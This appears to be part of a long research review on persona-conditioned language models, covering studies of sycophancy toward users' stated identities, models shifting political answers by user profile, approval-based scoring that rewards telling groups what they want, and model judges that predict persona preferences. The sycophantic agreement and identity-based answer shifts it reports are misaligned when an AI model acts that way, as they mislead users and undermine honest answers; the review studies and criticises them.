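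The researchers, most of them at Meta, generated 3,298 messages from invented personas. Each message contained a claim and was written to get the model to agree with it. Before the message, the researchers gave the model a one-paragraph profile of the persona who supposedly wrote it, a profile of someone else, or no profile.

Across 14 models, the matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The wrong profile barely changed it, so the presence of a biography alone wasn't the cause. The increase with the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no profile or conversation.

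Because every message already contains a claim, this experiment can't isolate the effect of identity as Fu and colleagues did. It measures how much a matching profile adds to the pressure from the claim. The matching profile may make the claim seem more plausible or the user more sympathetic, while a mismatched profile may seem irrelevant. Neither explanation requires a stereotype about a group. The experiment's strength is that the extra agreement is a fault regardless of the user's politics or whether she liked the answer.

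### When the model follows its own stereotype

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, describe a related fault called self-sycophancy, in which a model with no user to please follows its own stereotype of an assigned persona instead of the information it is given. Their human reference data come from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters answered a survey, received balanced briefings, deliberated and answered again. The voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

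The models took on the voters' demographic profiles and answered before and after reading the briefings. GPT-5.1's answers became 0.50 points more hostile. Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the change among the human voters. DeepSeek V3's answers hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles on topics such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the two models they tested this way, both became 0.75 points less hostile. The policy briefings therefore left GPT-5.1 about 1.25 points more hostile than the irrelevant articles did, which is consistent with political content triggering a partisan stereotype. More than half of Gemini's 1.36-point improvement with the briefings also appeared with the irrelevant articles, so most of that improvement can't be a response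 to balanced arguments.

The comparison with people is also uneven because the voters met one another, while the models in the main experiment only read. If the voters became less hostile because they met their opponents, we shouldn't expect the same change from reading alone. GPT-5.1's largest increase, 0.69 points, was for independents, who have no opposing party in the usual sense. There is good evidence that GPT-5.1 reacts strangely to policy briefings, but weaker evidence that a partisan stereotype is the reason.

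Self-sycophancy matters for persona-conditioned evaluation because a model could match a group's survey answers but fail to change those answers as the group's members would. It also resembles how GPT-OSS treated the left-leaning "Committed Conservative". In both cases, the model seems to give the label more weight than newer, more specific information.

### Which changes are legitimate

To be useful, an assistant has to take into account some of what users say about themselves. A 70-year-old who asks how hard she should train needs different advice from a 20-year-old, because her age affects what is safe for her, but it doesn't affect whether the government should raise the pension age. A reasonable test is whether the information changes the right answer to the question or only the answer the user is likely to prefer.

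Suppose a farmer asks about a carbon tax. The model can use diesel and fertiliser as examples and spend longer on agricultural exemptions than it would for a dentist. These are changes in wording and relevance. But if it lists every cost to farmers and leaves out a rebate they would receive, it shows what Fu and colleagues call selection bias. It should give both users the same account of the tax's size and expected effect on emissions.

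A verdict can depend on a preference the user has stated. If the farmer says her priority is keeping the farm in the family and asks which of two tax plans suits that aim, the model can recommend one. It should recommend the same plan to a university professor with the same farm and the same aim. But if she asks only whether the tax is a good idea, her occupation isn't a reason for the model to oppose it. The model can explain the disagreement or give a view, but it shouldn't give her one view and the professor another.

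Some identities change what a question means. A Catholic who asks whether IVF is permitted may want to know about church teaching as well as the law, so an answer that covers both is more useful. The model still shouldn't assume that she accepts the teaching.

The intermediate cases are harder to judge because any short answer has to leave facts out, and reasonable people can disagree about which ones a farmer needs. An evaluator can at least check whether changing the user's stated politics makes the model omit a fact that would matter to any user.

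### Why approval rewards the wrong changes

An evaluator might score personalised answers by whether the user would approve of them. This rewards useful examples and clear wording, but also conclusions chosen to please the user.

Suppose 60% of group A say yes to a policy and 60% of group B say no. Users from both groups ask for the model's view and approve if it matches their own. If the model knows only a user's group, it gets the most approval by always giving that group's majority answer. A model that ignores the group and says no half the time gets 50% approval. One that always says yes to members of A and no to members of B gets 60%, so it gains 10 points by giving the two groups opposite answers.

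If a share s of a group holds the majority view, always siding with the majority scores s − 0.5 higher than ignoring the group. In the profile of Faith and Flag Conservatives, 75% favour military strength over diplomacy and 53% are sceptical of political compromise, so siding with the majority would gain 25 points on the military question and only 3 on compromise.

The same arithmetic applies to factual questions. If 53% of a group believe a false claim about a vaccine and approve of answers that repeat it, a model maximises approval by repeating the claim to everyone in the group. A separate criterion for accuracy can detect this, but not a verdict tailored to the group on a question with several reasonable answers.

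Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training a model on well-meant rubrics can make it agree too much. They had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, write rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

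They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with these rubrics or with rubrics for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised the values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, but the difference was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others. So the risk depends on what a rubric says about the value, and giving the value a kind-sounding name does not prevent it.

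Real users don't always prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the margin was −2.3 points, a slight preference for less agreement.

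Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business about a study of perceived political bias, reports that more users trust models prompted to be more neutral. An evaluator who assumes that conservatives want conservative answers may therefore reward more sycophancy than conservatives would. Asking actual users reduces that error, but their approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate.

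### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It allows a model to mirror the user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral whatever the slant of the prompt. The rule against one-sided coverage doesn't apply when a user asks for a one-sided explanation, such as the best libertarian argument. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly says that ChatGPT's personalisation settings are supposed to change how the model communicates facts, not the facts themselves.

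The October 2025 evaluation has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model judge checks the answers for five faults, including political opinions presented as the tested model's own, one-sided coverage, and language that amplifies the user's stance.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, and that charged liberal prompts affected objectivity more than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found the larger shift with a conservative identity. The results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI measured how biased each answer was, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured which party's supporters it resembled.

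Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since February 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" method checks whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Like OpenAI's evaluation, it varies the user's request.

Neither method directly tests how a model answers a neutral question from a user who has mentioned her politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that GPT-5's answers went from mostly matching Democrats' to matching them on only about 15% of questions when the user identified as a conservative Republican. OpenAI's rule seems to forbid this change, but its evaluation varies the slant of the question, not the identity of the person asking, so a model could pass it and still change its answers based on the user's politics.

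## Model judges that score on a user's behalf

Asking a user directly is the surest way to find out whether an answer suits her. To save time and money, researchers often instead give a model judge her persona, a question, and one or two answers, and the judge predicts the rating or choice she would give.

Dong and colleagues published the prompt they used in 2024. This is a shortened paraphrase, filled in with the invented nurse from the first section:

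> Choose the answer this user would probably prefer, A or B, and rate your certainty from 1 to 100.
> Profile: woman, 68, retired nurse, attends church every week.
> Question: Should the state spend more on schools?
> Answer A: …
> Answer B: …

The format has changed little since. The judge in *EpiPersona* (2026) receives a conversation, two replies and a profile of the user's preferences, and must pick one of the replies. It has no option for cases where the profile doesn't show which reply the user would prefer.

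Some researchers use these scores in place of human ratings. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had a model score 2,000 answers as each of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Ten other judges scored the same answers for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, and a small statistical model learned to predict the characters' scores from the judges' scores. The statistical model explained about 58% of the variance in the scores of one randomly chosen character per answer, and about 70% of the variance in the average score of all 14.

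The second figure is probably higher because averaging removes the disagreement between characters, which makes the target easier to predict. Averaging doesn't bring the scores closer to human preferences, since no human rated anything. The statistical model gave harmlessness very little weight, which may reflect a language model's idea of a professor rather than professors' actual views. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular and leave the comparison with human ratings to future work.

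### How often the judge picks what the person picked

Dong and colleagues did compare judges with real people. They used survey answers from OpinionQA, essays responding to distressing news articles, Reddit posts, and PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated models' replies. The judge had to predict a person's choice for the surveys and ratings, and identify which of two texts the person had written for the essays and posts. Guessing would be right half the time.

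GPT-4 was the best of four models, with an average accuracy of 72.5%. Its average was about 65% without the Reddit posts, where it scored 94.6%. Dong and colleagues point out that those posts often reveal the answer, as when the profile mentions outdoor activities and one of the posts is about hiking.

They also ran the judge without any persona, which shows how much the profile contributed. The paper's caption attributes this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the figures match GPT-4's. "Highly certain" means the judge rated its certainty above 80.

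| Dataset | Right without persona | Right with persona | Right when highly certain | Share of cases highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM ratings | 68.5% | 72.8% | about 90% | 12% |
| OpinionQA answers | 57.5% | 63.5% | about 80% | 16% |
| News essays | 49.8% | 59.1% | 4 out of 4 | under 1% |

On PRISM, the profile added only about four points, so the judge's 72.8% mostly reflects its ability to pick the reply that people in general prefer, which is useful but isn't personalisation.

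Dong and colleagues blame much of the low accuracy on what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the profile contains too little information relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal her favourite drink. A test with human judges supports this explanation, since people did only slightly better than GPT-4 with the same profiles. Thirty American crowd workers judged 300 OpinionQA questions, and the majority vote of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4.

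A longer profile won't necessarily help. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that personas with demographics, personality and other details about real participants produced much the same preferences as personas with no features.

### Letting the judge abstain

If the profile is uninformative, the judge should flag it. Dong and colleagues first tried allowing a tie, but the models rarely chose it. Asking for a certainty rating worked better. On the OpinionQA questions where GPT-4 gave a high certainty rating, it was right about 80% of the time, against 60% on the rest. An evaluator can keep only the high-certainty judgments, though that discards 84% of the cases.

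This only works if the judge is more accurate when it is more certain. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it was highly certain than when it wasn't. GPT-4 sensibly became less certain there when Dong and colleagues cut the profile down to the person's religion, and the number of highly certain cases fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM, the same cut reduced the number only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right in 88% of them. It can't have learned much about those people from their religion alone. Dong and colleagues attribute the result to large differences in quality between the replies, so GPT-4 was probably certain because one reply was plainly better for almost anybody. Abstention on PRISM therefore tends to keep the cases where personalisation matters least.

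On OpinionQA, abstention removes questions with splits like 60/40, where the profile is a poor guide. But if 80% of users with a given profile would say yes, a well-calibrated judge can be highly certain of "yes", and it still rewards a model for giving the majority answer every time.

Dong and colleagues report that GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on high-certainty cases, 79% to 71%. Those percentages come from 48 and 42 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

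In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the judge first predicts whether the person has any preference between the answers, then predicts which one she prefers. The judge therefore has to consider "no preference" explicitly, which it could overlook if that were only a third option.

### Which groups a demographic profile helps

An average can hide that a judge works for some groups and fails for others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked at groups separately, using 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The raters used five-point scales to score how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were.

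The researchers tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated every text without a profile and then with the profile of a group, such as "woman" or "Black", or of a combination of two characteristics. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each point on the scale and compared it with the ratings of real members of that group, using the same kind of score as the original OpinionQA, where 1 is a perfect match. The effect of the profile is

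Δs = match with the group when the profile is present − match with the group when it is absent

A positive result means that the profile brought the judge closer to the group.

Without a profile, every model matched college-educated raters best, and every instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests) matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. The models matched men and women almost equally well. Leaving out the profile therefore doesn't make a judge neutral.

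Adding a profile had almost no effect on instruction-tuned judges on average, but the effect varied by group. It brought the judges closer to White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education, and moved them further from Black raters, Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, but the education results don't fit that summary very well.

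Profiles reduced the match with human ratings most on offensiveness. A Black profile lowered the match with Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from their ratings. For Black women, the match fell by 0.087. The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's average rating differed from the overall human average and how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned judges' ratings.

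| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, and White raters somewhat less. The profiles moved the judges' scores in the right directions but widened the gap between the two groups from 0.070 to 0.106. For women, the judges' scores showed a difference that barely exists among human raters. On politeness, the scores moved in the wrong direction for Asian raters.

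The exaggeration is too small to explain the drop of 0.074 on its own. Much of the drop seems to come from an error the judges made for everyone. On offensiveness, raising the instruction-tuned judges' ratings generally took them further from the human ratings, whatever the profile. On politeness, the judges started far too low, at an average of 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so almost any increase helped. An Asian profile could therefore do no harm on politeness even while moving the ratings in the wrong direction for Asian raters.

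The same problem complicates the results for base models, which haven't been instruction-tuned. Profiles improved their match with every group, and Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may be a source of the unequal effects. But base models overrated offensiveness without profiles, and adding profiles mostly lowered their ratings. Any prompt that lowered the ratings would have produced some of the same improvement.

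The texts were all in English, and the judges were all open models, so leading commercial judges may behave differently. The human figures for any single text are also noisy, because each text had only about six ratings in total.

### When the judge shares the model's stereotype

Suppose a chatbot assumes that Black users take offence easily, so it removes a mild joke from a Black user's draft speech. A judge model that is told to score as a Black user, and that makes the same assumption, will give the edit a high score. Both models may have learned the assumption from similar text, so the score may be less independent than it appears. The judge can rate a stereotyped answer as authentic because the answer matches its own stereotype.

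The 60/40 question shows why agreement is such poor evidence here. Suppose a model and a judge each predict the answers of group A's members, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If both judges follow the rule that members of A say yes, they agree 100% of the time, but each is right only 60% of the time. Adding a third judge that follows the same rule would keep the agreement unanimous without improving accuracy.

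In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges and people assessed answers on behalf of a persona, dimension by dimension. The judges agreed with one another in 91.7% of cases, but with people in only 58.9%. The people were not a reliable standard, since they agreed with one another in only 58.0% of cases. They were also guessing at the preferences of a user who might not share their own. The sample was small, and at least part of it consisted of cases selected because the judges agreed. The judges may have shared an error, or the human answers may have been mostly noise.

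Human raters from outside a group can share the stereotype too. Wang and colleagues often found that models write like outsiders, and an outsider who checks such text may find it convincing because it matches how outsiders see the group. High agreement between a model judge and outside raters could then mean only that the stereotype is widespread.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared people who predicted the judgments of their own gender with people who predicted those of the other gender. Those predicting the other gender made larger errors, especially women predicting men's judgments, while GPT-OSS-120B's errors were fairly stable whether it predicted men's or women's judgments. If an evaluator can't recruit members of a group, a model may be a better substitute than people outside the group.

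Judges can also reward the appearance of personalisation. *APM* reports that judges gave the larger of two Qwen models personalisation scores 16% to 30% higher than the smaller one's. Neither model had any information about the user, so the difference can't reflect adaptation to that user. Surface cues that imitate personalisation also raised scores.

### Judges tested against known answers

One way to avoid this circularity is to test the judge on cases where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *PersonaEval* (2025) tests whether models can identify which character is speaking in human-written dialogue from novels, scripts and videos. The best models were right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human participants. A judge that can't identify the speaker is unlikely to recognize whether the character is played well.

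*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with near misses. Each right case pairs a target personality trait, such as high agreeableness, with a response written to express it. The easy groups add a wrong case that pairs the same response with the opposite trait. The hard groups add two wrong cases that mix up different traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. GPT-5.4 ranked the right case first in 97% of the easy groups but only 45% to 47% of the hard ones.

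Li and colleagues propose having the judge assess how the response frames the task, how it relates to the other person, and its style, instead of giving one overall mark. For each aspect, the judge assigns a probability that the response fits the trait, and the final score is the average of the three probabilities. With this method, a much smaller Qwen model got 68% of the hard groups right.

The comparison overstates the structured method's advantage, though. GPT-5.4 used a five-point scale, so it could give a right case and a near miss the same score, and the strict measure counts a tie as a failure. The structured method uses probabilities, which hardly ever tie. On a second measure, which compares the cases in pairs and gives half credit for ties, GPT-5.4 scored 79% and the structured method 81%. A finer scale may therefore account for much of the gain. Some of the near misses may also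 be right, because a warm, talkative reply can be both agreeable and extraverted.

*PERSONA* (2026) checked its judge against three expert raters on personality traits and found an average correlation of 0.91. Traits are well suited to this check because psychologists have defined them, so an expert can recognise a careless reply without being careless. There is no comparable definition of how a Black woman or a conservative would answer. Passing these tests shows that a judge can apply a description, but a description of a demographic group may itself be a stereotype.

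### Criteria written without the persona

Another approach leaves the persona out of the rubric. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They made two versions of each request that differed only in whether the role was included.

A model that saw only the version without the role then wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions for each quality it had to assess, such as whether the answer shows expert reasoning. Its instructions ruled out any mention of a persona or role. A judge applied the same questions to the answers from both versions, and the share of questions passed became a score from 1 to 5. An answer could therefore gain nothing just by sounding like a cardiologist. (The criteria for style are an exception. They came from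 the version with the role, and Ji and colleagues used them only on answers to that version.)

The researchers tested eight models. With a role, scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 percentage points for four Qwen models, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change significantly. Scores for producing a complete, usable result, such as a working plan or piece of code, rose for every model except Claude, whose score fell by 4.7 points. Both gains remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

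Giving models a role made them much worse at meeting constraints that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a given phrase. Each request contained several of these constraints, and the share of answers that met all of them fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. This result is particularly convincing because it doesn't depend on a model judge. Answers with a role also tended to include more unsupported details, such as statistics and named institutions, but this was because they were longer. The difference disappeared after the adjustment for length.

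The main judge was a Qwen model, and Qwen models gained the most, so the judge may have favored its own family. Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude judges rescore 200 pairs. Scores for expert depth and usability still rose, but those for factual correctness and consistency rose with some judges and fell with others. Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing which version they were reading, and they agreed with the judge about as well as with one another.

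*The Severance Problem* (2026) uses a different kind of blinding, in which the judge is given the user's profile but not told which prompting method produced the answer. This prevents the judge from favouring a method, but it can still stereotype the user based on the profile.

### What each remedy fixes

Abstention is meant for personas that contain too little information. If the nurse's profile includes nothing relevant to school funding, a good judge abstains. But a stereotype can lead a judge to treat the profile as sufficient, and abstention doesn't help when the judge is confident and wrong.

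Criteria written without the persona stop an answer from earning marks through identity cues. An answer that mentions the nurse's church for no reason gains nothing, and it loses a mark like any other answer if it leaves out the cost of the policy. But these criteria also can't reward an answer for fitting her unusually well. For the Catholic who asks about IVF, a rubric written without her profile might not mention church teaching. Such criteria can show how a persona affects the general quality of an answer, but not whether the answer is faithful to the person. The model that writes them may also have a default perspective, as the judges in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* did. Ji and colleagues studied professional roles, so their gains aren't evidence about nationality, race or politics.

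Raters from the group can help detect misportrayal, because they can recognise when a text sounds as if an outsider wrote it. What the evaluator asks them matters. A member of group A who has to guess how another member would answer the 60/40 question can't expect to be right more than 60% of the time. If the evaluator instead asks 100 members for their own answers, about 40 will say no, and the evaluator can see the disagreement. But even members' own ratings measure approval, so an answer can score well because it agrees with the raters.

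Calibration on held-out human ratings compares the judge with ratings that were not used to build or adjust it. It is the only one of the four remedies that shows how wrong the judge is, and it can also correct some errors. For example, the politeness judges were 0.20 too low on average, so an evaluator could add 0.20 to every rating. The Asian profile would still push ratings the wrong way, so ratings for that group would need a separate correction. Neither correction would show which emails the judge had misinterpreted.

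The human ratings have to come from the people the judge stands in for, or the evaluator will calibrate it to outsiders' stereotypes. They also have to cover each group separately. For a judge that is correct about 63% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points takes roughly 360 independent choices per group. The test set should also include caricatured answers, because a judge can agree with people about ordinary answers and still overrate answers that fit its assumptions.

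## Describing a person by identity, by values or by past answers

The retired nurse's profile in the last section listed her sex, age, former job and churchgoing, none of which is about school funding. An evaluator could instead give the judge several pages about her life, a statement of what she cares about, or her answers to earlier questions. The table compares these options using invented details.

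| Description | Example | What it adds | What the model still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | "Woman, 68" | Any average difference between her group and others | What most members think, and that she agrees with them |
| Detailed biography | Her career, family, church and town | Circumstances that may bear on the question | Which details matter, and what she concluded from them |
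| Stated values or reasons | "A child's chances shouldn't depend on her postcode" | A reason she gave herself | How she would apply it here, and what she would give up for it |
| Earlier answers | She backed a library tax and opposed a new stadium | Her own judgments on related questions | That the new question resembles the old ones |

A longer description does not necessarily reduce the risk of stereotyping. A biography that mentions church three times gives a model three more chances to predict the person's answers from what churchgoers are assumed to think.

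### Why richer biographies add so little

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether richer personas help models predict the answers of specific people. They begin by splitting each answer in two:

answer = average answer to the question + this person's deviation from the average

Suppose people rate a policy 70 out of 100 on average and the nurse rates it 90, a deviation of +20. Part of that may be noise that would disappear if she answered again next month, and part may come from a habit of rating everything highly. The rest is her particular view of this policy, which is what an individual persona is supposed to capture.

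Ahn and colleagues measured the three parts with a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in deviations, general habits 6.4%, and views specific to the question 54.8%. People's particular opinions are therefore fairly stable, which leaves a lot for a model to predict. GPT-4.1 mini, given a persona built from each person's other survey answers, recovered about 10% of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

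In a second dataset, with 1,728 participants, they compared personas with different amounts of detail. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations, so a model that can't tell people apart scores 0. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the full record of each participant's earlier surveys, which covered personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences. The full record scored about twice as high as demographics, but its correlation was still only 0.21. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

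The records contained more information than the model used. A simple regression on the same records scored 9.00%, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question. The model's performance also varied with the subject of the question. In the dataset with repeated answers, it recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions outside that task. A plausible reason is that the personas contained facts related to policy views and little that was relevant to the other questions, although Ahn and colleagues point out that the model may have failed to use the information it had.

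Ordinary accuracy scores hide all this. By one measure, the simulated people were 89.0% as accurate as real people repeating their own answers, while predicting the average answer for everybody reached 92.6%. The average beat the model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

Like the demographic lookup table discussed earlier, this competitor uses real answers to the question. GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answers were off by 8.6 points on average, so it lost partly because it misjudged how people answer in general. That doesn't explain its failure to distinguish individuals, because correcting for the model's own averages raised its score on deviations only from 4.44% to 5.70%.

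Training on human answers made the problem harder to see. One such round of training raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance. The simulated group looked more like a varied human population even though its members resembled the real individuals less.

A biography might work better if someone first extracted the useful parts. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) condensed half of each of 14 historical autobiographies into about 5,000 words on how the subject reasoned. Models then predicted the subject's responses in the other half. The summary recovered most of the benefit of the full text, but it could make predictions worse when a question required recalling a fact. Gulaya developed the summarising tool and used model judges to score the predictions, so this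 is weak evidence about how well such a summary would represent a living user.

### Earlier ratings and the values behind them

Earlier answers are much more useful when they come from the same kind of task. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used datasets in which raters had judged things such as toxic conversations, hate speech and political questions. They set aside some of each rater's judgments and trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the rest. The model received either the rater's demographics, her earlier ratings, a value profile (a short text about her values), or no description of her at all. They tested it on raters it had not seen in training.

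Their measure is based on log loss:

information = log loss with no description − log loss with the description

In an invented example, the loss is 0.60 with no description of the rater, 0.50 with the rater's earlier ratings and 0.53 with a value profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile preserves 70% of the information in the ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the real profiles after reading the earlier ratings, so a profile can't contain more evidence about a rater than the ratings do. In the four large datasets, the profiles preserved more than 70% of the information in the ratings.

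Demographics generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement, even when the model received all of them together. The exception was OpinionQA, where they beat the value profiles because they included political affiliation. Political affiliation is a slightly odd demographic fact because, unlike age, it already summarises many of a person's political opinions.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups by the profile that best predicted their ratings. On the toxicity dataset, two groups preserved 60% of the information. One group's profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other's included "Sensitivity to potential harm". With four groups, members were spread almost evenly across every demographic category. On OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method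 had no access to the raters' ideology. So grouping people by their judgments can reveal an identity divide where there is one, without assuming it in advance.

These profiles are narrower than the word "values" suggests. For example, "high tolerance for offensive language" nearly restates how a person rates offensive language. A judge should be able to use it to predict that person's next toxicity rating well, but would learn very little from it about their view of school funding.

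A value can also produce a stereotype. In one example from ValuePrism, the dataset introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope*, the description "Strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy" led the model to give a 92% probability that choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. With "Prioritization of collective good over individual needs", it gave a 94% probability that the choice is immoral. Many people who value liberty also think their neighbours should get vaccinated. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value in the dataset as a separate "rater", but a person weighs several values against each other, which a rater with only one value cannot do.

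An inferred profile is also a guess. Someone may rate a joke as harmless because she values free speech or because she didn't understand it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that people may not want their values inferred. They suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles. That would be an advantage over a demographic label, because the nurse can correct "opposes public spending" but can't usefully edit her age.

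### When demographics work as a name tag

Demographic prompts may do badly only because nobody has trained models to use them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

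When the test used new texts but familiar raters, demographics improved the predictions. The ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. When the test used unfamiliar raters, demographics barely improved the predictions over using the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to recognise people by their demographics. If only one rater in the data is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as reliably as his ID number. They therefore compared raters with a unique combination of characteristics to raters with a common one. The large improvements were for the unique raters, and there was no consistent or substantial improvement for the others. The model had mostly learned how particular people rate texts, and little about the effect of age or race.

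A persona evaluation that uses the same people in training and testing can seem to show that a model has learned about a group when it has only memorised a few members.

Their score counts correct labels, so it could miss a small improvement in the predicted probabilities. But Sorensen and colleagues measured probabilities and also found little benefit from demographics in judgments of toxicity and hate speech. Together, the two studies are good evidence that common demographic labels are weak predictors of how an individual will rate a text, though they don't rule out differences between groups.

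### Values attached to a judgment

A person's values don't all bear on every decision. The nurse may think mainly about fairness when asked about schools and about loyalty when asked about her old hospital. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) therefore groups judgments instead of people. It forms the groups from the reasons given for each judgment, from a psychologist's list of ten universal values, or, if nothing better is available, from the rater's demographics.

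Their aim is calibration within each group. If a model gives a 70% probability that people who reason from a certain value will approve of something, about 70% of them should approve. They plot the actual frequencies against the predicted probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means that the model is overconfident. They also report AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

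On one set of moral judgments grouped by their reasons, a model trained only on majority labels had an AUC of 0.69 and a slope of 0.56. Parappan and Henao's method had an AUC of 0.78 and a slope of 1.00. On the toxicity dataset, grouped by demographics, their method raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.76.

The first comparison overstates how well any method can predict someone's judgment from her values, because during testing the model got each judgment's group from the reason given for that same judgment. Someone who explains that lying destroys trust has more or less told us whether she approves of the lie. A real evaluation often has to predict the judgment before the user has explained it.

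Some of the improvement in the demographic result may come from restoring minority labels, since the model that scored 0.66 was trained without them. A model that kept every annotator's labels but used no demographic groups scored 0.70.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions distinguish between individuals. In the 60/40 example, a model that gives every member of group A a 60% probability of saying yes is perfectly calibrated for A, but its predictions don't show which members would say no.

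### Variety without demographic labels

Some people use identity prompts only to get a wider range of responses. For example, a designer testing an app might assign different identities to a model because it seems an easy way to find problems she hasn't considered. She may not need to know what Black women or millennials think of the app.

Wang and colleagues tested whether those identities need to be demographic. They prompted their four models to say how they would reply to a friend who was moving to another planet, to describe harms that might come from an app for renting other people's personalities, and to give an opinion on technology in therapy. For each type of persona, they collected 99 answers per question, 33 for each of three identities. The demographic types included race, gender, age and disability, and the alternatives were political leaning, Myers-Briggs personality type,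 astrological sign, and random personas written by crowd workers.

They measured the range of the answers with two embedding-based metrics and a count of the distinct positions taken. No model needed demographic personas to reach the widest range. The random personas generally did best, except with Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, where star signs and personality types did well. Answers without a persona usually had the narrowest range.

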